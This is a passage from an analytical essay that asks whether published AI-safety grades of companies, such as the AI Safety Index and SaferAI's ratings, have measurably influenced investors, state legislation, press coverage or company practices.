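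It is not known whether officials considered the grades and dismissed them or never saw them. A defence ministry has particular reasons to ignore them, because it can test a model for its own purposes and may value capability above a published policy. Since 2026 the AI Safety Index has also included an indicator on military use, so a company's grade partly depends on whether it does the work a military buyer wants.

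State lawmakers are a more natural audience for the grades. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all deal with safety at the graded companies. In California, legislative staff write a public analysis of each bill before a committee votes on it, often describing the problem the bill is meant to solve. A statement there that no company had scored above a C+ would be easy to find and would show that the grades had become part of the argument for the bill.

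If a bill's analysis used the same arguments as the index, that would not show that the grade had changed any votes. Staff could have got the arguments from the index, from a campaign group, or from a news story about some other failure. The people who produce the grades also influence law-makers in other ways. Sneha Revanur, who served on the Institute's first panel, founded Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

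The timing of legislation doesn't help establish an effect either. California passed SB 53 after the July 2025 grades, but its legislature had already passed another AI safety bill in 2024, before SaferAI or the Institute had graded any company. The governor vetoed that bill shortly before SaferAI issued its first ratings, and Chow mentioned the veto in his report as an example of how slow governments had been.

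### Why an effect could be hidden

Low grades are so common that readers may learn little from them. The average score in the first index was about 1.25 out of 4.3, roughly a D+, and the highest grade was a C. An investor who already believed that AI companies were careless would have learned only that Meta was somewhat worse than the rest.

If investors marked down the whole industry in response to the grades, an event study would partly miss it. Large technology companies make up a big share of the S&P 500, so a fall in all of them would also lower the study's benchmark. Comparing Meta with the Nasdaq would hide even more of the fall. There is no sign of such a reaction in December 2024, when technology shares were rising, but the same problem would arise with any later edition that reporters treated as bad news about the whole industry.

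Press coverage of the grades also included more dramatic news. Carrier Management's report connected the December 2025 edition with suicides and self-harm linked to chatbots. Axios' story on the July 2026 edition included warnings from a UN conference held the same week, where Secretary-General António Guterres said this might be the last generation able to set the terms of coexistence with machines. If a customer or a senator became worried that week, the grade would be one of several possible causes, and probably not the most memorable.

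Some readers may discount the grades because of who issues them. Axios reported that the Institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several prominent members of its panel share its concerns. This gives a company an easy answer when an investor or reporter brings up a low grade. It doesn't make the grades wrong, and people who study a danger are often worried about it.

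Reporters have had clearer effects when they exposed something specific than when they covered low grades. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after press reports on its non-disparagement clauses, and British lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind about one model's missing documentation. A reader of a story about a D+ can't easily tell what the company would have to do to earn a B.

TIME reported in July 2025 that SaferAI had lowered Anthropic's score partly because the company had changed its policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models, dropping commitments to deal with insider threats by the time of the release. "That's very bad process," Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told the magazine. Anthropic did not immediately respond. SaferAI's new method also contributed to the lower score.

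### Does the influence work slowly?

The graders mostly don't claim that a low grade causes an immediate loss. Campos told Chow in 2024 that the ratings might pressure companies to improve their internal processes. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the Institute's first panel, said in its press release that such evaluations can highlight good practices and "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". If they are right, a two-day test of share prices would miss the effects, which would come through staff who use a grade to argue for more resources and through lawmakers who gradually come to see voluntary promises as inadequate.

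xAI provides the best evidence for this view. When it scored zero in October 2024, Campos said he hoped that it would "publish something in the next six months" so that SaferAI could update its grade. xAI published its draft framework about four months later, and its score rose to 18%. Under SaferAI's new method, xAI couldn't have scored anything without a published framework. Campos told Semafor that companies had initially not even been writing down their plans. His hope was fulfilled, but the Paris deadline fell within those six months too.

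The evidence about staff comes mainly from the graders. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Kulp in December 2025 that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. He cited the number of companies answering the survey, which measures only cooperation with the Institute.

Tegmark has used coverage of the grades to argue for regulation. In Kulp's article, he called for an agency that would require companies to convince experts that their models are safe before selling them, and he complained that AI was less regulated than sandwiches. The article gives his proposal more space than any one company's grade. The index therefore gives its publisher regular opportunities to argue for a law in the national press. In the British parliamentary record, members complained about broken promises without citing a grade, which suggests that law-makers can take up the argument without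 using the grades.
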